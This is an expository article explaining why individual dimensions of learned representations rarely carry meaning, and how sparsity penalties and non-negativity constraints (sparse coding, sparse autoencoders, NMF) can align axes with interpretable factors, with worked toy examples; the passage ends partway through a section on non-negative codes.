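# Sparsity and Non-Negativity as Routes to Interpretable Representations

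## Why a single dimension of a learned representation usually means nothing

Machine-learning models handle a word, an image or a passage of text as a list of numbers. This list, called a vector, is the model's *representation* of the input, and each position in it is a *dimension*. A word embedding gives each word in the vocabulary a single fixed vector, typically with tens to hundreds of dimensions, which an algorithm learns from the contexts in which the word occurs in a large body of text. Neural networks, including the language models behind today's chatbots, also compute vectors at every layer as they process an input. The numbers in those vectors are the network's *activations*.

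Such vectors are informative as wholes, since words with similar meanings lie close together, as usually measured by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. But a single dimension usually has no clear meaning. One way to check is to sort all the words by their value on that dimension and read the words at each end of the list. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, give the result for the word "pear". They built their vectors by singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique that reduces a large table of word counts to a few hundred directions along which the counts vary most. The nearest neighbours of "pear" were other fruits (mango, plum, cranberry, blueberry and melon). But the dimension on which "pear" had its largest weight had action, records, government, record and search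 at its positive end, and sound, need, s, species and award at its negative end. The rest of the vector consisted of small positive and negative values on several hundred dimensions, all of which were also active for abstract nouns and function words.

Older representations of text, such as tables of word counts, did not have this problem. Each dimension of such a table is the count of one word, so anybody can read it, but the table misses that two different words may mean the same thing. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how dense neural embeddings capture context but lose the readable dimensions. Newer models still have this problem. *ISBC* (Iacus and Qi, 2026) starts from the observation that the coordinates of pretrained text embeddings are hard to interpret.

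### The freedom to rotate

Much of the explanation is a short piece of algebra. Many methods for building or analysing representations share one form, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes for network activations:

x ≈ Dz + b

Here x is the vector to explain, and D is the *dictionary*, a matrix whose columns are directions. The *code* z lists how much of each direction to add, and b is a constant offset. In a factorised table of word counts, x is a word's row of counts and z is its embedding. In work on neural networks, x is the activation vector, and the researcher computes z afterwards. A code is *dense* if nearly all its entries are non-zero.

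Suppose that training picks D and z only to make the reconstruction error small. Take any invertible square matrix R of the right size, replace D by DR, and replace every code z by R⁻¹z. Then

(DR)(R⁻¹z) + b = Dz + b

The reconstruction of every input stays the same, and so does the error, although every entry of the code may have changed. If R is a rotation, the lengths of the codes and the angles between them also stay the same, so each code keeps the same nearest neighbours.

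Suppose a representation has two factors, fruit and law, and codes "pear" as (1, 0) and "judge" as (0, 1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes "pear" to (0.71, −0.71) and "judge" to (0.71, 0.71). Both codes still have length 1 and are still at right angles, but the first dimension now scores pears and judges equally, so its list of top words would mix fruit with lawyers. The objective has no term that favors the original axes over the rotated ones. With three hundred dimensions there are infinitely many such rotations, and almost none of them align every axis with a single factor.

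Word2vec-style embeddings, which a small network learns by predicting words from their contexts, have the same freedom. In *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, Zobnin (2017) points out that their training objectives usually depend only on products of word vectors with context vectors, so one can transform the word vectors by any invertible matrix and the context vectors by its inverse without changing the objective. Zobnin then trained two models on the Russian Wikipedia with the same settings and compared the 50 highest and 50 lowest words on each dimension. The raw dimensions of the two models had much less in common than the leading dimensions did after an SVD had put both models on comparable axes. Names given to the raw axes of the first model would therefore not carry over to the second.

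In the same paper, Zobnin scores a dimension as interpretable if similar words have similar values on it. Summed over all dimensions, this score equals the sum of the squared similarities of all pairs of words. Rotation does not change those similarities, so by this measure it can only move interpretability between dimensions, not increase the total. The measure is Zobnin's own proxy for human judgement, and the total interpretability that people perceive may change under rotation. Still, the result is a reason not to expect much from rotation alone.

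Contrastive learning on images trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one picture and dissimilar vectors to different pictures. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, prove that any unconstrained objective that depends only on similarities or distances between pairs has rotation symmetry, meaning that an optimal solution is still optimal after it is rotated. In the networks they inspected, planes and dogs could have similar values on a single dimension.

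The "pear" dimension with action, records and government on it was probably not an accident of a random start, because an SVD can't be rotated freely in this way. Zobnin notes that if the singular values (the amounts of variation along each direction) are all different and positive, the axes are unique up to order and sign. SVD takes the direction with the most variation, then the direction with the most remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. This rule has little to do with meaning, though it sometimes produces readable axes. Zobnin found surnames, foreign words and function words among the first axes of the Russian models. Further down, the singular values were nearly equal and the axes stopped being reproducible. A dimension can therefore be meaningless either because its axis is arbitrary or because the rule that chose it has little to do with meaning.

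Neurons, the individual units of a network, are a partial exception. In some layers, each number passes separately through a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Rotating the vector before that step changes what the network computes, so the axes matter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a privileged basis and contrasts it with the residual stream, where no operation singles out the axes. The residual stream is the running vector to which every layer of a language model adds its output. Even with a privileged basis, neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than there are dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

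### What an extra assumption has to do

Psychologists ran into the rotation problem generations ago, a history Rohe and Zeng (2020) recount in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*. In the 1930s, Louis Leon Thurstone wanted to reduce many people's answers to many test questions to a few scientifically meaningful factors, such as linguistic or mathematical ability. In 1956, Anderson and Rubin showed that if the factors follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, every rotation fits the data equally well, which seemed to make the individual factors uninterpretable in principle. Practitioners kept rotating factors anyway and found it useful. Rohe and Zeng explain this with Maxwell's theorem that, among distributions of independent variables, only the Gaussian is unchanged by every rotation. Independent factors with any other distribution therefore leave some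 trace of their axes in the data, which a suitable method can detect.

That more hopeful case assumes that the factors combine linearly. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) considered models that may combine them in any way. They proved that any set of independent, continuously varying factors can be scrambled in infinitely many ways, so that every new variable depends on every old one, without changing the distribution of the data. An algorithm that sees only unlabelled data therefore cannot distinguish the original factors from the scrambled ones. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets, and found that random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They concluded that separating factors without labels requires inductive biases in both the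 model and the data.

*Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) defines an *inductive bias* roughly as whatever leads a learning algorithm to one solution over another for reasons other than the observed data. The idea goes back to a 1980 paper by Tom Mitchell, who later co-wrote the "pear" study. *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) distinguishes assumptions about how the data arose from assumptions about what a solution should look like. The distinction matters here because a constraint on the solution helps only if the data suit it. An inductive bias doesn't guarantee a good solution. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) points out that at least one of the generalisations that fit the training data gets every new case wrong.

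A code is *sparse* if most of its entries are zero for any one input. L0, the number of non-zero entries, measures sparsity directly. In the toy case, "pear" has an L0 of 1 before the rotation and 2 after it. Training by small adjustments cannot use L0, because changing an entry from 0.71 to 0.70 doesn't change the count. The usual substitute, as Barez and colleagues explain, is a penalty on L1, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. In the toy case, L1 rises from 1 to about 1.41 after the rotation, whereas the sum of squares stays at 1. Halving every entry of the code and doubling the length of every dictionary direction would halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, so methods prevent this by fixing or capping the length of the directions.

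*Non-negativity* is the condition that every entry of a code is zero or positive. Some methods also impose it on the dictionary. A code without this condition is a *signed code*. In the toy case, non-negativity rules out the 45-degree turn, which would give "pear" an entry of −0.71. It also rules out every other rotation except one that only relabels the axes. Wang and colleagues use this same two-by-two example. If the codes are instead (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), so that each word has a good deal of both factors, the axes can turn by up to about 26 degrees either way without making any entry negative. Non-negativity therefore determines the axes only when some inputs have almost entirely one factor.

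### The thesis in four premises

The claim that these two constraints lead to readable dimensions depends on four premises, any of which could fail while the others hold.

1. Concepts are present one by one or in small numbers. For word meanings, Murphy and colleagues argue this from psychology. When researchers ask people to list the properties of a concrete thing, the pooled answers usually come to about 10 to 20, with little overlap between different kinds of thing, and it would be wasteful to remember that dogs do not have wheels. This is decent evidence about what people bother to mention, and weaker evidence about the statistics of text. For network activations the premise is more of a working assumption. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, introduces it as a belief that dense activations are sparse combinations of unknown vectors.

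2. The constraints make axes line up with those concepts. Here there are theorems, with conditions attached. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, show that an ideally trained classifier with enough units recovers the underlying factors only as linear mixtures. In one of their settings, non-negative activations and a preference for low total activity then give each unit a single factor, provided there are exactly as many units as factors. Some ambiguity is beyond the reach of any such constraint. Zhao notes that if two features always occur together in the data, reconstruction cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions.

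3. People can recognise the result. An axis may follow a real regularity that nobody has a word for. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information and explicitly allow for concepts that have no natural human description. Nor is it safe for a researcher to look at a list of top words and declare it coherent, since a motivated reader can find a theme in almost anything. The premise needs tests in which people can get the answer wrong.

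4. What holds for word vectors holds for network activations. The equation is the same in both cases, but the objects are not. A word has one embedding, whereas its activations change with every context and are working parts of a computation, so a direction that reads well to a person might play no role in what the network does. There is also some doubt about the equation itself. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that networks represent concepts as directions to be added together as a useful approximation, with known counterexamples, and they treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis that nobody has yet established.

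## Sparsity: how having few active dimensions can fix the axes

Reconstruction error alone leaves the axes of a code free to rotate. Sparse coding restricts that freedom by adding to the objective a penalty that grows as more entries of the code become active. The preference for few active parts is much older than its use on neural networks. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, recount how statisticians in the 1960s and 1970s looked for models with only a few variables, partly because such models were easier to interpret. Signal processing engineers later rebuilt each signal from a few elements of a fixed, hand-designed dictionary.

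### Learning the dictionary from data

The step from a fixed dictionary to a learned one came from neuroscience. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to explain the behaviour of simple cells, neurons in the visual cortex that each respond to structure at one place, one angle and one scale. They conjectured that natural images have "sparse structure", so that a few elements out of a large set are enough to describe any one image. In the notation used above, and leaving out the constant offset, they looked for a dictionary D and codes z that minimise

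‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ S(zᵢ)

Here x is a small patch of an image, written as a list of pixel values. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S is a penalty applied to each entry of the code, and λ sets the weight of that penalty against the error. Olshausen and Field tried three versions of S, including the absolute value, which makes the second term an L1 penalty. All three gave similar results.

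Both D and z are unknown, so the algorithm starts with a random dictionary and alternates between them. For each patch, it holds the dictionary fixed and finds the code that minimizes the objective. Then it holds the codes fixed and moves each dictionary direction slightly to reduce the remaining error. Olshausen and Field updated the dictionary after every 100 patches, and it settled after about 4,000 updates. *Universal Regularizers For Robust Sparse Coding and Modeling* (2010) describes this kind of alternation as the standard approach because the joint problem is non-convex, which means it can have many local minima. The answer may therefore depend on the starting dictionary.

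Olshausen and Field trained 192 directions on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes. Most directions became short oriented edges at various positions and scales, much like the patterns that simple cells respond to. Principal components analysis, which gives the same result as SVD on centred data, had produced patterns spread across the whole patch instead.

Nobody knows the true factors of a photograph, so artificial images give better evidence about the axes. The test images combined known ingredients (single pixels, striped gratings, or small overlapping striped patches), each of which was rarely active. The algorithm recovered the ingredients in every case.

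In the experiment on photographs, the trained code's sparsity is only weak evidence that the data consist of sparse factors, because the penalty pushes any code towards zero, whatever the dictionary. Kurtosis, which measures how sharply a distribution peaks and how heavy its tails are, was 20 for codes from the learned dictionary, but it was already 7 for codes from the random starting dictionary. A Gaussian would have a lower kurtosis than either.

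In a follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field examined dictionaries with more directions than the input has dimensions, which is the case that matters for superposition. Many different codes can then rebuild the same input exactly, and the sparsity penalty determines which one is chosen.

### Why L1 stands in for L0

L0, the number of active entries, is the most direct penalty, but it is hard to minimize. Choosing the best 10 directions out of 1,000 means comparing about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations, and the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Mairal and colleagues put the practical limit for exact solutions at around 30 variables. L1 is easier to minimize because, for a fixed dictionary, the problem is convex and an algorithm can descend to its lowest point.

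It is less obvious why a penalty on size should produce exact zeros. Take one entry z, and let β be the value that reconstruction alone would give it. The objective is then

½(β − z)² + λ|z|

For positive β, the solution is z = β − λ if β is larger than λ, and zero otherwise. With λ = 0.3, a β of 1 becomes 0.7 and a β of 0.2 becomes exactly 0. If a squared penalty, (λ/2)z², replaces the L1 penalty, λ|z|, the solution becomes β/(1 + λ). Then 1 shrinks to 0.77 and 0.2 shrinks to 0.15, and the solution is never zero unless β is. Mairal and colleagues compare the penalties to forces. The L1 penalty pulls an entry towards zero with the same strength at every distance, whereas the pull of the squared penalty weakens as the entry approaches zero.

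L1 is only a substitute for L0, the count of active entries, and for some data sets a larger λ even gives a code with more active entries. However, *Universal Regularizers For Robust Sparse Coding and Modeling* notes that L0 and L1 have the same solution under certain conditions. Roughly, the dictionary's directions must not overlap much, and few of them may be active at once.

### Two factors, with and without sparsity

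In the earlier example of fruit and law, only one factor is active at a time, and the 45-degree rotation raises the L1 norm of each code from 1 to 1.41. Smaller rotations also raise it: a rotation of θ degrees gives an L1 norm of cos θ + sin θ, which is 1.16 at 10 degrees. Reconstruction is equally good at every angle, so minimizing the L1 penalty is what recovers the true axes.

Now suppose both factors are always active, with independent values u and v spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average size of each is 0.5, so the expected L1 on the true axes is 1.00. After a 45-degree rotation, the entries are (u + v)/√2 and (v − u)/√2, and their absolute values add up to √2 times the larger of |u| and |v|. The larger of two independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the expected L1 is 1.41 × 2/3, or about 0.94. Because the penalty is lower on the mixed axes, an algorithm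 that minimises it perfectly will return two dimensions that each blend both factors.

This happens because u and v often partly cancel, so a rotated entry such as (u + v)/√2 is near zero more often than u or v alone, while the total squared length of the code stays the same. A non-negative code cannot use cancellation in this way.

Between these extremes, suppose that each factor is independently on for a share p of the inputs and takes a uniformly distributed value when it is on. The expected L1 is p on the true axes and 1.41p − 0.47p² after the rotation.

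| Share of inputs on which each factor is on | Expected L1, true axes | Expected L1, axes turned 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.14 |

In this toy case, each factor needs to be absent from only a little over 12 percent of inputs for the true axes to have an advantage. Their relative advantage grows as the factors become rarer, from 18 percent at p = 50% to 37 percent at p = 10%.

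The result also has a statistical interpretation. In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), Olshausen and Field point out that choosing a penalty amounts to assuming a distribution for each entry of the code. The absolute value corresponds to an exponential distribution, with a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, and the penalty finds the axes more easily when the factors have this shape. Independent Gaussian factors of equal variance give the same expected L1 at every angle, which agrees with the old result that their rotation cannot be determined. Evenly spread factors have a flatter distribution than a Gaussian, and for them the penalty favors rotated axes over the true ones.

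### Are the factors of meaning sparse?

The main argument that word meanings are sparse comes from the property lists that Murphy and colleagues cite. These lists contain about 10 to 20 properties for each concrete concept, with little overlap between domains. Limbs belong to animals and wheels to vehicles, and some properties are narrower still, such as antennae for insects or screens for electronic devices. A full vocabulary therefore needs many properties, but each word needs only a few. Nearly every concept lacks wheels, so that property falls near the bottom row of the table.

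Murphy and colleagues argue that storing what a concept lacks is wasteful. This argument supports non-negativity at least as much as sparsity, because a sparse code could still use some of its few nonzero entries to record what a concept lacks.

Their own sparse word vectors had about 50 active dimensions per word. This is the same order of magnitude as the property lists, but the resemblance doesn't show much, because the number depends on λ, which the researchers fixed at 0.05, and the vocabulary covered some 40,000 common word forms, not just concrete nouns. The total number of dimensions is more informative. On tests of word similarity and category membership, SVD did best with 200 to 300 dimensions, while the sparse model needed at least 1,000 to perform well, as one would expect if most properties apply to only a small part of the vocabulary.

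Researchers later applied sparse coding to the activations of language models, and Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) summarize this work in a table in *From superposition to sparse codes*. Activations have no counterpart to the property lists. Klindt and colleagues instead argue that the variables underlying the world the network represents are likely to be sparse, because any one image contains only a small subset of all possible objects. This is plausible for objects, but less so for properties that every input has to some degree, such as brightness or the length of a text.

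### Shrinkage

Even where the factors are sparse, an L1 penalty makes the remaining nonzero values systematically too small, an effect called *shrinkage*. In the one-entry example, the penalty removed the small value but also cut the large one from 1 to 0.7. Researchers have measured shrinkage most closely in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a wide, sparse code. Each unit of that code is called a *latent*. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a single latent z and λ = 1. Minimising (1 − z)² + z gives z = 1/2, although z = 1 would rebuild the input perfectly.

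The amount of shrinkage varies. One measure is the scale of the reconstructions relative to the originals, where 1 means no shrinkage. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024) reports values of about 0.98 for SAEs trained on a chess model and about 0.80 for SAEs trained on an Othello model.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trace the problem to each entry of the code having two jobs, detecting whether a latent is active and estimating by how much. Only detection needs the penalty, so their "gated" SAE computes the two separately and penalises the detection step. It needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction.

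*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) drops the L1 penalty. Its TopK method keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0 directly. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested for shrinkage on a small artificial network with known features by freezing the dictionary and the choice of active latents, then refitting only the latents' sizes. Refitting raised the sizes by 22.5 percent in the L1 autoencoder and closed 91.2 percent of its reconstruction gap, but hardly changed the sizes under TopK.

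Shrinkage probably harms reconstruction more than readability. If the dictionary directions are at right angles, the penalty subtracts the same amount from every active entry, so the inputs that activate a dimension most stay in the same order. If the directions overlap, shrinkage can do more damage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that rescaling the shrunken values does not fully repair an L1 autoencoder, because the penalty has also affected the directions it learned. Even so, raters in their small blind comparison found no clear difference in interpretability between gated and ordinary latents.

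### How sparse is sparse enough?

Researchers must also choose λ or k, and reconstruction error is a poor guide. Bal's artificial network compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and kept 22 of the features. A feature counted as recovered if some dictionary direction had a cosine of at least 0.9 with it. With TopK at k = 13, the error was 0.0003, but the autoencoder recovered 11 percent of the 22 features. At k = 4, the error was over thirty times larger, but the autoencoder recovered all 22. The L1 autoencoders showed the same pattern less sharply. As L0 fell from about 15 to about 4, recovery rose from 15 to 77 percent while the error more than quadrupled.

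Too much sparsity can also make an SAE mix features. Even k = 4 was more than enough for this network, because an average input had fewer than two active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested what happens when L0 is too low. They built artificial data from 50 features, with random correlations between them and an average of 11 active at a time. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features. At 18, it mixed some of them but still got many right, while at 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

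This happens because of the training objective. With room for only 5 latents, the SAE must leave out some active features. It can reduce the average error from a missing feature by adding a little of that feature to another's direction if the two often occur together, or subtracting a little if they rarely do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might therefore pick up a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

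They then compared the trained SAE with one built from the true features, holding both to an L0 of 5. The trained SAE's mixed dictionary had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum, so training moves away from it wherever it starts. This undermines the common practice of ranking SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lower curve, because the correct dictionary would rank below the mixed one.

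No one knows the true L0 of a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it indirectly in two small models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, by measuring how much the dictionary directions overlap. In the artificial data, overlap was lowest at the true L0. In the language models, it rose sharply once L0 fell below roughly 200. Small sets of latents also predicted labels best at about that L0 in a benchmark of over 100 tasks. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. The estimate is rough because overlap stayed low over a wide range in one Gemma layer, and the best sparsity level may differ from latent to latent.

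Two hundred active latents out of 32,768 is still sparse, at 0.6 percent, but it is a long list for a person to read for every word of a text. Researchers who want a readable list therefore have a reason to choose an L0 lower than the one that best separates the features. If they don't know which L0 separates the features best, results on artificial data suggest guessing high. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 during training still learned the correct features, while one whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 never fully recovered.

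## Non-negativity: parts that add up and cannot cancel

When both factors were always active in the earlier two-factor example, an L1 penalty preferred the mixed axes, because positive and negative amounts partly cancelled. Non-negativity removes that option. Take an image of just two pixels and a dictionary with the directions (5, 4) and (4, 4). A signed code can rebuild the image (1, 0) exactly:

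1 × (5, 4) − 1 × (4, 4) = (1, 0)

Each term is more than five times as long as the image, and nearly all of it cancels. Neither direction resembles the image. If the code must be non-negative, the best approximation is 0.12 × (5, 4), which gives (0.61, 0.49) and a squared error of 0.39. The error remains because both directions add to the second pixel and neither can subtract from it.

If the dictionary must be non-negative too, only directions that are zero on the second pixel can be used to rebuild (1, 0) exactly. Zeros in the data therefore force zeros in the dictionary, and a direction that covers only a few pixels can look like a part of something.

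### Factorising faces and encyclopedia articles

*Non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF) imposes the constraint on both the code and the dictionary. The inputs form the columns of a table X, and the researcher chooses a number of directions, r. The algorithm then looks for a dictionary D and a table of codes Z, with no negative entry in either, that minimise the squared error ‖X − DZ‖². Lee and Seung (2001), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, give two update rules for this, which work entry by entry:

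Z ← Z × (DᵀX) / (DᵀDZ)

D ← D × (XZᵀ) / (DZZᵀ)

The algorithm starts from random positive numbers and alternates between the two rules. In the first rule, the numerator measures how much a direction overlaps with the input, and the denominator measures how much it overlaps with the current reconstruction. The ratio is above 1 when the reconstruction has too little of that direction, so the entry grows, and below 1 when it has too much, so the entry shrinks. Multiplying a positive entry by a positive ratio keeps it positive, so no signs need correcting.

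In the two-pixel example, with the dictionary held fixed and a starting code of (1, 1), the first step gives (0.065, 0.059). The first entry then rises towards 0.12 and the second falls towards zero. Lee and Seung proved that the error never rises from one step to the next, but they could guarantee only a local minimum, so a different starting point may produce different parts.

The best-known result comes from Lee and Seung (1999), in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*. They looked for 49 directions in 2,429 hand-aligned frontal photographs of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels. Principal components analysis produced "eigenfaces" with positive and negative regions, and some of these eigenfaces resembled distorted whole faces. NMF produced small local patches, including several versions of mouths and noses in different places or shapes. Lee and Seung used a slightly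 different error measure, but report that squared error gives similar pictures.

They also tried vector quantisation, which describes each face by exactly one direction, and got 49 typical whole faces. That code is non-negative and as sparse as possible, so a non-negative, sparse code isn't enough to produce parts.

NMF also worked on text. From word counts in 30,991 encyclopedia articles, Lee and Seung learned 200 directions, each a list of weighted words. One list began with court, government and council, and another with president, served and governor. NMF represented the article on the United States Constitution largely as a sum of these two. The word "lead" ranked high in one direction with metal, copper and steel, and in another with person, rules and law.

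The evidence consists of pictures and word lists that Lee and Seung selected and interpreted themselves, with no test by independent judges. They warned that the method might not find parts in images of objects that are seen from very different angles or have many moving joints.

### A cone around the data

Whether the parts depend on the starting numbers is a question about geometry. Each input is a point, with one coordinate per pixel. The non-negative combinations of the dictionary directions fill a cone with its tip at the origin and the directions as its edges. A non-negative code can rebuild all the inputs exactly only if they all lie inside this cone. A non-negative dictionary keeps the cone within the *non-negative orthant*, the region where no coordinate is negative. For two pixels, that region is the upper right quarter of the plane. An exact NMF is thus a cone with r edges that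 contains the data and lies within the orthant.

Often many cones fit. Suppose the inputs are (2, 1) and (1, 2). Each of these dictionaries rebuilds both of them perfectly:

| Dictionary directions | Code for (2, 1) | Code for (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| (3, 1) and (1, 3) | (0.625, 0.125) | (0.125, 0.625) |
| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The first dictionary consists of single pixels and the last consists of the inputs themselves, with infinitely many others in between. In 2003, Donoho and Stodden showed in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* that infinitely many dictionaries also fit whenever every value in the data is strictly positive. The data points then lie away from the boundary of the non-negative region, so the cone that encloses them can widen or narrow.

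They also gave three conditions under which only one cone fits. They had in mind images of an object with several parts, each of which can take several positions.

1. Every image is a non-negative sum of non-negative parts.
2. Each part in each position has at least one pixel of its own, which is lit when that part is in that position and dark otherwise. This is *separability*. For text, the equivalent would be a word that only one topic uses.
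3. The data include every combination of positions.

Under these conditions, any exact NMF with the right number of directions must recover the true parts, up to order and scale. The third condition matters because it ensures that each part is absent from some images, and those images lie on the faces of the orthant.

Donoho and Stodden tested this on 256 drawings of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. Lee and Seung's algorithm found all 16 combinations of limb and position, but faint traces of the torso, which was in every drawing, appeared on several of the limbs.

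The ghosts follow from a construction that *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) uses to prove a general limit. Suppose a dictionary has one direction for the torso and another for a raised arm. We can add a little torso to the arm direction and use slightly less of the torso direction in each drawing where that arm is raised. Every drawing stays the same and no number becomes negative. This works whenever one part is present in every input that contains another. Every input that contains a dog also contains an animal, so non-negativity alone cannot determine a dictionary that has a direction for each.

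Separability alone does not make the parts unique. In the two-pixel table above, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a pixel of their own, yet other dictionaries fit the same inputs. Gillis and Rajkó explain that the parts are unique if the codes are separable too, meaning that each part also has at least one input that contains nothing else. Uniqueness is possible without this, however. They give a table of four inputs made from three parts that has only one exact NMF with three parts, even though every input mixes two parts and one part has no pixel of its own. A weaker requirement, the *sufficiently scattered condition*, guarantees uniqueness in many such cases. Roughly, the codes must spread out far enough to surround a round cone that touches every wall of the orthant, and so must the rows of the dictionary.

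*Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) reports that codes with zeros in random places very probably meet the condition once each dimension is zero for r − 1 inputs, where r is the number of parts. With 49 parts, 48 images without each part would be enough. According to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), codes typically meet the condition in practice, but dictionaries often don't. Checking the condition is NP-hard in general, although Gillis and Luce did it in reasonable time when the number of parts was not too large, in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software* (2024).

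Some of the zeros that help to determine the parts of the faces may have come from preprocessing. Before the factorisation, Lee and Seung rescaled the brightness values to a mean and standard deviation of 0.25 and clipped them to the range from 0 to 1, so any pixel more than one standard deviation darker than average became exactly zero.

A unique answer can still be wrong. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish getting the same representation on every run from recovering the factors that generated the data. Donoho and Stodden's result gives both, but only for data that really are sums of parts.

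### Adding sparsity to the factorisation

NMF often produces many zeros, but only as a side effect. Hoyer's *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* (2004) reran NMF on two collections of faces. It again produced parts from the collection that Lee and Seung had used, but it produced whole faces from the ORL collection, as an earlier group had found. This makes sense because the ORL faces are less well aligned, so a pixel that shows an eye in one photograph may show a cheek in the next.

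Hoyer's remedy was to let the user set the sparseness of either factor directly. For a vector with n entries he defined

sparseness = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

where L2 is the vector's ordinary length. The value is 1 if a single entry is non-zero and 0 if all entries have the same size. As he raised the sparseness of the ORL dictionary from 0.5 to 0.75, the whole faces gave way to parts. But when he instead fixed the sparseness of the *code* at 0.8, on the well-aligned faces, parts gave way to whole faces. With few directions available per image, each one has to cover more of it.

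A sparse code doesn't always lead to smaller or simpler units, and whether to make the code, the dictionary or both sparse depends on the data. In Hoyer's example of a doctor studying diseases, the code should be sparse because most diseases are rare, but the dictionary need not be, because one disease can cause many symptoms. On patches of natural scenes, plain NMF gave round blobs, while a sparse code with an unconstrained dictionary gave oriented edges.

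An earlier experiment shows more exactly what a sparsity penalty adds. In 2002, Hoyer, in *Non-negative sparse coding*, combined NMF with the L1 penalty:

½‖X − DZ‖² + λ Σ Z, with D ≥ 0, Z ≥ 0 and every direction of length 1

The sparsity penalty can sum the entries of Z without taking absolute values, since none of them are negative. Hoyer built images of 3 by 3 pixels from six single bars and four double bars. Plain NMF with six directions found the single bars, but with ten directions it missed some of them. Hoyer's method found all ten bars.

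Adding a double bar to the dictionary does not reduce the error of plain NMF, because two single bars already rebuild it exactly. It does reduce the penalty. To draw a double bar of brightness 1, the entries of the code must total 2 × √3, or 3.46, with two single bars, but only √6, or 2.45, with a double bar. Whether a common combination gets its own direction therefore depends on the penalty as well as the data.

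### When only the code is non-negative

Many later methods use *semi-NMF*, which requires the code to be non-negative but lets the dictionary contain negative values, usually because the data contain negative numbers. Murphy and colleagues built their sparse word vectors with semi-NMF. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied it to activations inside three families of language models because those activations often include both positive and negative values. Full NMF remains possible when a network's activations are never negative, and Roberts (2025), in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, describes methods that use it to extract concepts.

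The signed dictionary brings some cancellation back. Take the two images (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the directions (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Then

⅔ × (2, −1) + ⅓ × (−1, 2) = (1, 0)

and swapping the two amounts gives (0, 1). Both codes are positive, yet each image uses both dimensions, and the negative entries of the dictionary do the cancelling. In geometric terms the cone has lost its outer wall. Donoho and Stodden point out that any cone around the data can always be replaced by a larger one, so a non-negative code alone never determines the parts.

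When the dictionary can have negative entries, an extra rule can still single out one solution. One such rule fixes the scale of the codes and then chooses the dictionary whose directions span the smallest volume. In the example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) span an area of 1, while (2, −1) and (−1, 2) span an area of 3, so the rule picks the single pixels. Saha, Barbarino and Gillis (2025) note in *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* that this rule gives a unique answer even with a signed dictionary, provided that the true codes are sufficiently scattered and the number of parts equals the rank of the data. A sparsity penalty also favors the single pixels in this example. If all directions have length 1, the L1 norm of each code is 1 with the single pixels and √5, about 2.24, with the other pair.

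Training under the constraint also differs from training a signed code and deleting its negative entries afterwards. *Inference via Sparse Coding in a Hierarchical Vision Model* (2021) makes this point about images, where the constraint leads the algorithm to find patterns that combine without ever appearing in inverted contrast. Deletion only removes what the negative entries contributed.

### Do people store only positive facts?

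Murphy and colleagues argue that it would be wasteful to remember what a concept lacks, such as wheels on a dog. They conclude that a cognitively plausible representation stores only positive facts, which for a vector means having no negative entries.

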